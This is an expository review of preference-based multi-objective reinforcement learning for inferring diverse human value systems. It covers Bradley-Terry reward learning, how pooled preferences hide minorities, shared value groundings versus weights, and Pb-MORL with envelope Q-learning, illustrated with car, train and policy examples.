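# Recovering the diversity of human value systems with preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning

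## Background: values as rewards and priorities as weights

Preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring several goals, and behaviour that serves them, from people's choices between pairs of options. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that drives a car, by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Multi-objective methods keep a separate reward for each goal, and preference-based methods estimate rewards from human comparisons so that engineers do not have to write them by hand. Researchers in value alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have begun to combine the two to describe what people across a society mean by values such as safety or comfort, and how differently they rank them.

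### A car with two goals

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for every step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. The discount factor is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. For a car crossing a small town, a state records where the car and the nearby pedestrians are, and the actions are to drive on, turn or brake. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one trip.

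The passenger wants to arrive soon, and the people on the pavement want to stay unhurt. An engineer could combine both concerns into one number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual process, in which the engineer sets penalties, trains the agent, and adjusts the penalties until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this makes engineers guess at trade-offs that other people ought to decide. It also makes the result hard to explain, because a single score shows that one action was worse than another but not what was lost.

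A multi-objective Markov decision process has a vector reward with one component per objective. This approach has been tried in driving, where *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports better results from agents with separate rewards for safety and speed than from comparable single-objective agents.

Suppose the car loses one point of promptness at every time step and one point of safety each time it passes close to a pedestrian. The table below shows the totals for three possible trips. The last two columns are weighted sums, explained after the table.

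| Trip | Promptness | Safety | Score with weights 0.7, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct street | −4 | −3 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| Detour | −7 | 0 | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| Detour with a missed turn | −8 | −1 | −5.9 | −3.1 |

The missed turn makes the trip slower and more dangerous than the detour, so nobody who cares about these two values has a reason to want it. One outcome dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, which here are the direct street and the detour. Strictly, the front consists of policies compared by their expected totals, and each trip here stands for a policy that always takes it. The reward vector alone does not determine which of the two the car should take.

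Weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent the relative importance of the objectives. Linear scalarization multiplies each component of the reward vector by its weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.7 on promptness and 0.3 on safety, the direct street scores 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−3) = −3.7, which is higher than the detour's score. If the weights are swapped, the detour scores higher.

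Weights can be read as exchange rates between rewards. Someone with the first pair would give up about 0.43 of a time step (0.3 divided by 0.7) to avoid one close pass, and someone with the second pair would give up about 2.3 steps. The detour adds exactly one step per close pass avoided, so the first person would reject it and the second would take it. Weights mean little without the units of the rewards. If the engineer measured promptness in seconds instead of time steps, the same priorities would need different weights.

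Weighted sums are easy to interpret, and they reduce the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward. But fixed weights can't represent a passenger who tolerates one close pass but finds a second intolerable. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a linear sum may miss the intended behaviour for this sort of reason, and that non-linear alternatives describe people better but complicate the algorithms. There may also be points on a Pareto front that no choice of weights makes best.

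### Disagreement over meaning and disagreement over importance

Two residents of the town both dislike how the car drives, but they disagree about what safety means. One thinks it means keeping a distance from pedestrians. The other thinks it means driving slowly, and does not mind a close pass at walking pace. Two other residents agree entirely on which trips are safer but disagree about how much safety matters. One would accept a ten-minute delay for the safer trip, while the other would not accept a two-minute delay.

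*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this distinction. A grounding defines what each value means in a given setting by ranking the options according to how well they serve that value. A value system is a person's overall ranking of the same options, and it reflects how much each value matters to that person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to trajectories. The reward vector represents the grounding, so the sum of its safety component along each trajectory should rank trajectories by how safe people consider them. The weights represent the value system. A society can therefore share one reward vector while its members hold different weights.

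Overall choices alone do not separate values from priorities. A resident who picks the direct street may care little about safety, or may care a great deal about it and think the street is safe. Both papers therefore use separate questions about which of two options serves safety better, which serves promptness better, and which the person prefers overall. An answer counts as 1 if the first option wins, 0 if the second does, and 0.5 for a tie.

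Separating values from priorities assumes that people share an understanding of what the values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in the same society come close to agreeing on this within a given area of life, such as medicine. They cite the World Values Survey, an international opinion study, as evidence that priorities differ much more. But Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that context changes both how a person interprets values and how the person ranks them. For example, someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. A shared grounding and stable weights seem reasonable for one narrow task, such as driving through one town, but less plausible when the same model has to cover many tasks. The assumption of a shared grounding can at least be tested by measuring how well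 such a grounding reproduces individual judgements.

### From comparisons to scores

Few people could state their weights if someone asked, and a request to rate a car trip at −3.7 would baffle anybody. Saying which of two trips is better is much easier. The Bradley-Terry model connects such answers to numerical scores. If R(A) is the total reward of trajectory A and R(B) that of trajectory B, then

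P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, because the formula equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))). For the resident with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the direct street scores −3.7 and the detour −4.9, a difference of 1.2. The probability that this resident picks the direct street is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. For the resident with the opposite weights, the difference is −1.2 and the probability is 0.23. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Doubling every score keeps the ranking the same but raises 0.77 to 0.92, so rewards on a larger scale describe a person who chooses more consistently.

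To learn a reward function, an algorithm applies the formula in reverse, looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works for fairly complex behaviour. They compare the reward to the Elo scale in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. As the agent acts, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network adjusts its reward estimate to fit the answers while the agent trains on that estimate. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time was enough for the agent to learn most of the original tasks, which were Atari games and simulated robot movements. The researchers also assumed a 10%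 chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

That random-answer term treats inconsistency as error around one underlying reward. This is reasonable for a single rater or for raters who want the same thing, but it is a poor model of a group whose members want different things.

### What pooled answers hide

Suppose half the town's residents are hurried, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other half are cautious, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Researchers repeatedly ask everyone to choose between the direct street and the detour, and record the choices without names. Hurried residents pick the direct street 77% of the time and cautious residents 23%, so the pooled choices split evenly. The difference in score that best fits an even split is zero, so the learned reward rates the two trips as equally good.

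In a second town, every resident weighs promptness and safety equally. Both trips score −3.5 for all of them, so they are equally likely to choose either one. The pooled data from the two towns are the same, but nobody in the second town minds which street the car takes, while half the residents of the first get the trip they like less whichever street it takes. Collecting more pooled data would never help distinguish the towns, because pooled data don't record who gave which answer.

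The smaller group fares worse when the groups are unequal in size. If 80% of the town is hurried, the pooled share for the direct street is about 66%, and its fitted reward is about 0.67 points higher than the detour's. A policy that maximises this reward takes the direct street on every trip, even though the fitted preference seems mild, so the cautious fifth of the town never gets the detour it prefers.

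*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) states this in general form for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version of Christiano's method that developers use to tune language models. A single reward trained on everybody's comparisons is fitted to the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. From this the paper derives a lower bound on how much worse a group does under the shared policy than under one trained for that group alone. The bound rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and falls as its share of the data grows. The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is a strong name for it, because the bound is close to zero when groups differ only slightly, and a shared policy may then serve everyone tolerably well. Its experiment shows a worse case, with a majority set up to prefer film reviews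 with positive sentiment and a minority set up to prefer short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text regardless of length.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as one instance of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that when hidden context is present, the standard fitting procedure ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, they win against the others. This ranking can fail to reflect how much each option matters to different people. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families.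 The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, so most users gain a little while poorer students lose advice they depend on. Because the procedure works like a vote, raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences to shift the learned reward in their favor.

Averaging can still be reasonable when people must share one system. A town has one set of traffic lights, for example, so its residents need some compromise. But with a pooled reward, the fitting procedure sets the compromise without anyone choosing it or being able to inspect it afterwards.

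### Several value systems instead of one

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the available ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI all require decisions to weigh several potentially conflicting factors. This is a reason to use reward vectors, but reward vectors alone don't account for differences in how people weigh those factors. Vamplew and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a single utility function for everybody may just represent the population's average preferences and neglect minority views.

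Liscio and colleagues divide value inference into three steps. Value identification determines which values matter in a given context. Value system estimation estimates how each individual ranks them. Value system aggregation combines the individual rankings into a consensus for the society, which may stay close to the majority or minimise the distance to the person it fits worst. They note that when people cluster around different positions, a single consensus may represent none of them, and they call for several consensus value systems in such cases.

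The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turns that suggestion into a learning problem. It defines a society's value system as a shared grounding, a set of value systems built on it, and an assignment of each person to one of them. The number of value systems can range from one, which is a single consensus, to one per person, which fits everyone but doesn't summarise their values. The aim is a small set between these extremes, and two scores, representativeness and conciseness, express the balance. In the divided town, a good answer would contain two weightings, one for the hurried residents and one for the cautious ones.

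This approach merges two of the three steps of value inference, estimation and aggregation, because it learns the groups and their weights together from the comparisons. It also learns what each value means from examples, which value inference leaves out. It does not cover the remaining step, identification, so somebody has to supply the list of values beforehand.

In 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the aim from one-off choices to sequential decisions, where each group needs a policy as well as a set of weights. Hurried residents would get a car that takes the direct street, and cautious residents one that takes the detour. A theorem in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) partly supports this idea. If answers contain no noise, a policy that is optimal for one group is also Pareto-optimal for the preferences of all the groups together, so the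 pooled comparisons give no reason to discard it or to prefer it over another group's policy. A taxi can switch policies between passengers, but someone must still choose which policy a bus follows when it carries both kinds of resident.

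## Learning what each value means from comparisons

To give each value its own reward, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from answers to questions about that value alone, such as which of two trips is safer. These answers only rank the trips, but the weights on the values also depend on how much safer one trip is than the other.

### One reward per value

Each answer y is 1, 0 or 0.5, as before. People need not answer the same questions. A neural network takes the features of an option, such as the duration, price and number of changes of a train journey, and outputs one score per value. For trajectories, the network scores each state and action separately.

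The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two safety scores into a probability p that the first option is safer. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The direct street and the detour had safety scores of −3 and 0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.95 that the detour is safer. A resident who agrees adds a loss of 0.05, and one who disagrees adds 3.05. If a resident calls the trips equally safe, the loss is 1.55, which would fall to 0.69 if the network gave the two trips equal scores. The method averages each person's losses before averaging across people, so answering more questions does not give anyone more influence.

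This version of the loss comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), a companion article about individuals rather than societies. The 2025 paper has log p in both terms, which must be a misprint, because the loss would then not depend on the person's answer.

### Coherence

The loss is useful for training but hard to interpret. Coherence is simpler, because it counts the judgements that a grounding gets right. If J is the set of people and D_j is the set of comparisons that person j made about a value, then

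coherence = 1 − (1/|J|) Σ_j (1/|D_j|) Σ δ(p, y),

where the inner sum runs over the comparisons in D_j. The term δ is 0 if p and y lie on the same side of 0.5 or both equal 0.5, and otherwise it is 1. The coherence of a whole grounding is the average over its values. A score of 1 means that the grounding reproduces every answer, and random guessing scores about 0.5 when there are no ties.

Suppose two residents judge the same four pairs of trips for safety and disagree about one pair. Any reward must contradict at least one of them on that pair, so coherence can't exceed 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. Predicting a tie on that pair lowers the maximum to 0.75, because a tie counts as wrong against both answers.

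### Why meaning and priorities need a joint fit

Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards can fail, although it would be simpler. The supplement to the 2025 paper gives a counterexample. In a version of the example about trips, X is the fastest and least safe, Y is the safest and slowest, and Z lies between them on both values. Overall, the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The table compares two groundings, listing promptness before safety, and scores the trips with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

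| Trip | Grounding A | Score under A | Grounding B | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Y | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| Z | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.46 |

Both groundings put the trips in the right order on each value, so both have a coherence of 1. Any safety weight between 0.3 and 0.5 reproduces the person's overall ranking under A, but no weights reproduce it under B. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, X beats Y only if w₁ > w₂, and Y beats Z only if w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > w₁. Both conditions cannot hold. Grounding B places Z on the straight line between X and Y, so Z's weighted score always falls between theirs and Z can never come last.

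The single-value answers show that Z is middling but not how good it is. The overall choices supply some of that information, since someone who ranks the compromise last must find it fairly poor on both values, provided that a weighted sum describes their preferences. But a person may dislike compromises for a reason that no weighted sum can express. A joint fit would then lower Z's promptness and safety scores to reproduce the ranking, and the learned meaning of safety would partly reflect that dislike.

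### Putting coherence first

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write the task as a two-level problem. The inner level finds the groundings with the highest coherence. The outer level looks for the groups and weights that best balance representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is how well people's overall choices match their group's value system, and conciseness is how much the groups differ. Several groundings can tie for the highest coherence, as A and B do, so the method must be able to pick whichever one suits the weights.

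The algorithm turns the inner level into a penalty. It minimises

value-system loss + λ₁ × loss for value 1 + λ₂ × loss for value 2 + …

The numbers λ are Lagrange multipliers, each of which sets how heavily errors about one value are penalized. After each training step on the network and the weights, the algorithm compares each value's coherence with the best it has reached so far. The multiplier rises in proportion to the value's loss if coherence is below that best, and shrinks slightly otherwise. The penalty therefore keeps growing for a grounding that sacrifices coherence on safety, for example, to fit people's overall choices.

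The algorithm uses the best coherence so far as its target because the true maximum isn't known in advance. Zero loss would not work as a target, because cross-entropy never reaches zero with finite scores. In the version for trajectories, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raise only the multiplier of the value that is furthest below its best. They also smooth the record of the best coherence, since a small batch of comparisons can score well by luck. Both papers print a minus sign before the penalty in the main formula, but the 2026 pseudocode adds the penalty, which is necessary to discourage errors. The scheme is a heuristic. If training never finds a highly coherent grounding, the target stays low and the multipliers stop rising too early.

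### The price of interpretability

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested these choices on data from 388 travellers who picked between Swiss train routes, with time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort as the values. The table gives their results with all travellers in a single group.

| Method | Representativeness | Coherence: time | Coherence: cost | Coherence: comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
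| Joint fit with multipliers | 0.807 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grounding first, weights second | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Joint fit, multipliers fixed at 0.01 | 0.895 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.949 |
| Plain reward model | 0.964 | about 0.5 or lower | about 0.5 or lower | about 0.5 or lower |

The joint and sequential fits both reproduce all the single-value judgements, but the joint fit gets nearly six percentage points more of the overall choices right. The sequential fit trained for 20,000 steps in each of its two stages and the joint fit for 5,000 steps, so a lack of training doesn't explain the gap. The problem in the counterexample therefore seems to occur in real data too.

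With fixed multipliers, the model fits more of the travellers' choices, but its time component contradicts more than a third of the judgements about which route is more time-efficient, so that component's fitted weight of 0.154 can hardly represent the importance of time. The plain reward model learned only from overall choices and treated all the travellers as one person. It predicts 96.4% of the choices correctly but has no components that match the named values.

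Each traveller made nine choices. On average, the plain model gets about 0.3 of them wrong and the interpretable one about 1.7. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. This is plausible, but they report no test of these models on choices kept out of training, and a flexible network can memorise its training data, so the real loss of accuracy from interpretability may be smaller. Each traveller also saw different pairs of routes, so no two of them could disagree about the same pair, and the plain model could fit differences between people as if they were differences between routes.

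The interpretable model also explains less than its perfect coherence suggests, because it puts a weight of 0.99 on comfort. The researchers labelled a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both counts, they gave no label, so the model could rank either route as more comfortable. They suspect that it learned to rank these routes in a way that fit the travellers' overall choices. Coherence is measured only on the labelled pairs, so it stayed at 1.000. The comfort component may therefore also reflect whatever else drove people's choices.

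### Weights depend on the scale of the rewards

Even if the comfort component meant only comfort, its weight of 0.99 would be hard to interpret, because weights depend on the units of each component. Consider a resident who weighs promptness and safety equally, with weights of (0.5, 0.5). For this resident, the direct street and the detour each score −3.5, and the detour with a missed turn scores −4.5. Suppose an engineer then measures promptness in tenths of a time step, which multiplies that component by 10. With weights of (1/11, 10/11), the scores become −6.36, −6.36 and −8.18. Every score is 20/11 times the old one, so the ranking and the resident's choices stay the same, even though the weight on safety has risen from 50% to 91%.

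In the train study, the network's scores could be negative numbers of any size. A tiny weight on time could multiply a very large time score, so the weights alone can't show how much each value influenced the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a traveller who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the traveller takes the motorway, which is less efficient, despite the double weight on efficiency.

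Comparisons between groups are more robust. The ratio of the promptness weight to the safety weight is 5.4 times as high for hurried residents as for cautious ones (about 2.3 against 0.43). Measuring promptness in tenths would divide both ratios by ten and leave the 5.4 unchanged. So as long as two groups share a grounding, their weights can be used to tell how much more one group cares about promptness relative to safety than the other does. Averages across separate training runs, such as those in the 2025 paper, can't be compared this way because each run may use a different scale.

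The Bradley-Terry model does have a unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from a broader family by fixing the scale of the random noise in people's answers at one. With a difference of one point, people pick the higher-scoring option 73% of the time. If residents judge promptness almost without error but hesitate about safety, the promptness scores will be more spread out, so the same priorities will produce a smaller weight on promptness.

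This only works if the hesitation appears in the data. When people answer each question once and never contradict themselves, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues limit this by training on labels of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, so that for a pair on which everyone agrees, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. They also keep each step's reward between −1 and 1 in one simulated environment and between −100 and 100 in the other. These settings help determine the resulting weights.

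### What comparisons leave undetermined

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable only up to a constant, because the model uses only the differences between scores. This is harmless here because adding a constant shifts all the weighted totals equally.

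According to *ResponseRank* (2025), comparisons among a fixed set of options determine the distances between them only if the comparisons form a strongly connected graph. However the options are split into two sets, each set must contain an option that was chosen over one in the other set at least once. Trips X, Y and Z fail this condition on promptness because the person never says a slower trip is the faster one. The comparisons therefore determine the order of the trips but not the distances between them, which is why both groundings in the counterexample fit.

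Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce how often people prefer each option. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model, with closeness weighted towards pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned meaning of safety therefore depends partly on which trips the researchers chose to ask about.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether exact scores exist. If they do, the log odds that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to zero, as do the log odds around any longer cycle. When the test fails, the fitted reward can even reverse the ranking that people would give after deliberation. But passing the test doesn't show that the scores reflect what people value on reflection, because a habit of favouring familiar formats or concise answers also passes perfectly. Similarly, residents who call the familiar street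 safer out of habit could produce a fully coherent safety reward.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats ambiguity as acceptable when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. If one component of a reward vector is ten times too large and its weight is ten times too small, the car drives exactly as before. But a report to the town council on how much residents value safety would be wrong, because it would rely on the weights themselves.

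One remedy is to ask people how much better one trajectory serves a value than another. In their article on individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues record the answer as y, which can be any number between 0 and 1. They prove that if a chain of such comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned reward for those trajectories equals the true reward up to a constant. They also prove that two groundings rank trajectories alike under every set of weights if they differ only by constants and a positive factor, which must be the same for every value.

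In simulations, the learned groundings agreed with the true ones on at least 98.7% of comparisons in a firefighting task and on all of them in a road network. But the simulation calculated the degrees of preference from the true rewards, and few people could supply such numbers. The article suggests using ratings instead. The exponential formula converts ratings of 5 and 3 into a preference of 0.88. On a scale twice as long, those ratings would become 10 and 6 and the preference would be 0.98, so the choice of questionnaire would affect the weights.

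Weights can remain uncertain even when the grounding is almost perfect. In a road network based on Shanghai, the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers measured sustainability by fuel use and efficiency by travel time, which tend to rise and fall together. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. From the driver's routes, the algorithm inferred weights of 0.148 for sustainability, 0.405 for comfort and 0.447 for efficiency. These weights still led to nearly the same average fuel use, comfort and travel time, and predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random trips.

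### Do people share the meanings?

In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defended the assumption of a shared grounding with ideas from psychology and sociology. They argue that all humans have moral intuitions, though culture shapes them, and that socialisation passes values from one generation to the next. In 2026 they added that people's value systems can be compared only if they have a common grounding. That is true, and the comparison between hurried and cautious residents relied on one, but the fact that a consensus would be useful is not evidence that it exists.

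The article on individuals notes that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, depending on the context. Both that article and the 2025 paper acknowledge that the assumption of a shared meaning for each value may fail in multicultural societies. The 2026 paper on societies proposes, as future work, rewards that differ between people.

None of the three papers measures whether real people agree on what each value means. In the train study, the researchers derived the single-value judgements from the timetable and the fares, so a shorter journey was more time-efficient for everyone by definition. In the simulations, all the agents share one true reward vector. High coherence in these tests shows that the algorithm can recover agreement that the researchers built in. People are unlikely to disagree about which journey is faster or cheaper. They have more room to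 disagree about comfort, since a traveller with heavy luggage may mind an extra change while another minds a longer wait, but the researchers left those cases unlabelled.

If meanings differ, a shared grounding can misrepresent people badly. Suppose six out of ten residents think safety means keeping a distance from pedestrians, and four think it means driving slowly. They compare a fast trip that keeps its distance with a slow trip that passes close by. The most coherent reward rates the fast trip as safer, as the six do, since a predicted tie would count as wrong for all ten. One of the other four cares only about safety and picks the slow trip. The shared reward rates that trip as both slower and less safe, so no weights can explain her choice, and the method counts it as an error. Pooled answers caused the same problem for the cautious residents, but here it affects the meaning of a single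 value.

An average coherence score would not reliably show whether people mean different things by the same word. A score of 0.9 could mean that everybody disputes a tenth of the judgements, or that one person in ten disputes all of them. To distinguish these cases, researchers could have several people judge the same pairs, repeat some of the questions, and report coherence for each person. The repeated questions would show how often people contradict themselves. If people disagree with each other much more often than that, it would suggest that they mean different things by the word.

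## Sampling trade-offs between objectives

Even when each value has its own reward, a car needs a policy for each way of weighing the values. An algorithm can sample weightings from the whole range and train a policy for each, without knowing which weightings people hold. This approach takes more computation as the number of values grows, and it misses some reasonable compromises altogether.

### Which policies a weighting can select

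Suppose a car can follow four policies. The table gives each policy's expected point totals (higher is better) and its scores for three values of w. Promptness has weight w, and safety has weight 1 − w.

| Policy | Promptness | Safety | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
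| D | 9 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.25 | 7.5 |

C scores highest when w is below 4/11 (about 0.36), A when w is above 2/3, and B in between. Hayes and colleagues call a set like A, B and C a convex coverage set, because it contains a best policy for every weighting. An algorithm that tries values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 finds C four times, B three times and A four times.

D is on the Pareto front, since no other policy is at least as good on both values. But no weighting selects it, because D beats A only when w is below 0.6 and beats B only when w is above 0.69. This happens because the front dips below the straight line from A to B at D. A passenger who insists on 9 points of promptness and then wants as much safety as possible would choose D, but no weighted sum can represent that preference.

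A car that randomises can do better than D on average. If it follows A two thirds of the time and B the rest, it averages 9 points of promptness and 2 of safety. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) notes that weighted sums recover the whole front when such mixtures make it convex. Randomising helps a taxi company that cares about averages, but not the passenger, who gets only 7 points of promptness on a third of the trips.

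### Comparisons under given weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for all weightings from comparisons alone. Their algorithm, Pb-MORL, shows a teacher two segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory, together with a weighting. The teacher says which segment is better under that weighting, or that neither is. If R₁ and R₂ are the discounted reward vectors of the two segments, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

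P(segment 1 preferred under w) = exp(w·R₁) / (exp(w·R₁) + exp(w·R₂)),

where w is now the whole list of weights and w·R is the weighted sum. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random and later by following its policy for some weighting. It stores each step with the reward vector that the current model predicts.
2. Every 500 iterations, the algorithm picks 300 pairs of segments from this memory and draws 10 weightings from a uniform distribution over all of them. The teacher judges every pair under every weighting.
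3. The reward network trains on the answers with the cross-entropy loss.
4. The algorithm recalculates the rewards of all stored steps with the updated network, so that old experience stays usable.
5. A policy network, which takes the weights as an input alongside the state, trains on these rewards.

An operator can later change the car's behaviour without retraining by changing the input. For example, Mu and colleagues suggest raising the weight on safety in bad weather.

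Each round of questions requires 3,000 answers. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than eight hours to complete one round, while Christiano's raters spent at most five hours on a whole task. In their experiments, Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by having a program answer the questions.

The answers are unusually informative, however, because comparisons under several weightings can determine the relative scale of the rewards, which comparisons on one value at a time leave open. For example, if two segments have the same totals as policies A and B, the teacher switches from B to A at w = 2/3, where promptness counts twice as much as safety. At that weighting, A's 3 extra points of promptness must therefore be worth as much as the 6 points of safety it loses, and any reward vector that fits the answers has to keep this ratio.

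### How envelope Q-learning reuses experience

The policy in step 5 learns by envelope Q-learning, from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019). Its Q-function, Q(s, a, w), estimates a vector of the discounted total future reward on each objective if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy for weights w.

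After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards a target. The target is the reward vector r just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′, w′).

A simpler algorithm sets w′ = w and picks the action a′ with the highest weighted score. Envelope Q-learning searches over a′ and w′ together for the highest value of w·Q(s′, a′, w′). It can therefore use what the agent has learned to do under other weights w′, while still scoring the results with w, the weights it is training for.

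Suppose the agent is training for w = 0.5 and the only good continuation it knows under those weights is worth (10, 0), like policy A. Under w = 0.4, it has already found one worth (7, 6), like policy B. With equal weights, (10, 0) scores 5 and (7, 6) scores 6.5, so the envelope update uses (7, 6) immediately. The simpler update would keep using (10, 0) until the agent rediscovered B while training for w = 0.5.

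The environment's response to an action does not depend on the weights, so the algorithm can also reuse each stored step to train for many weightings. It cannot search over every w′, so it searches a sampled batch. The training loss starts as the squared distance between the vectors y and Q and gradually shifts to the difference between their weighted scores. Yang and colleagues introduced this shift because the front consists of many separate solutions, which makes the squared distance alone hard to minimise.

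They prove that each exact update, applied to all states, actions and weights, multiplies the largest error in weighted score by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, 69 updates at least halve the error. Repeated updates converge to the best achievable score for every weighting. Where two policies tie, as B and C do at 4/11, the vector may belong to either. The proof does not cover neural networks or sampled weights.

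The experiments suggest that the method still works well with both. In one task, an agent walks down a binary tree to one of 64 fruits. The fruits have different amounts of six nutrients, and each is the best choice under some weighting of those nutrients. Yang and colleagues measured coverage with an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions that it found. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the simpler update scored 0.914. Coverage fell for both methods when the tree had 128 fruits. In a Super Mario game with five objectives, the envelope method had an average utility of 321 and the simpler update 163, but the standard deviations over five runs were 147 and 78.

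Yang and colleagues also tested whether a trained agent could infer a hidden weighting from single-number rewards. In each test, one objective had all the weight. After 15 episodes in the fruit tree, the agent always assigned a weight of at least 0.75 to the right nutrient. After 100 episodes of Super Mario, it gave the largest weight to the wrong objective in two of five versions of the game. Yang and colleagues call these results good alignment, which seems too generous for Super Mario. An agent that has a policy for every weighting can still be poor at inferring which weighting someone holds.

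### What the theorems guarantee

Mu and colleagues prove four theorems about what a teacher's comparisons can reveal. They assume that the teacher can compare any two segments under any weights, and that the teacher's answers are transitive, don't change over time, and follow from a true reward vector whose weighted values are bounded. They also assume that a policy that is best for one set of weights stays best for sufficiently close weights, so a finite grid of weights can represent the whole range.

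This last assumption cannot hold at every weighting, because then a single policy would be best for all of them and there would be no trade-off to learn. In the example, the best policy changes from C to B as w rises past 4/11. The argument only needs a grid fine enough to put at least one point in the range of weightings where each policy is best. Eleven points are enough in the example, but nobody knows in advance how narrow the narrowest range is.

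The first two theorems concern an idealised procedure that compares all policies at every point of the grid. Every policy it selects is on the Pareto front if the segments are infinitely long, and together these policies make up the whole front if the front is convex. Strictly, the weights must also be positive, because a teacher who gives safety no weight has no preference between policies worth (10, 0) and (10, −3).

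Finite segments are enough if any two of them differ sufficiently in value. If γ is the discount factor, r the largest possible weighted reward per step, and δ the smallest difference between two segments, the required length H satisfies

γ^H ≤ δ(1 − γ) / (2r).

With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, and δ and r both equal to 1, the theorem's condition requires H to be at least 528 steps. The experiments use segments of 3 to 10 steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter segments may work, but the theorem doesn't explain why they do.

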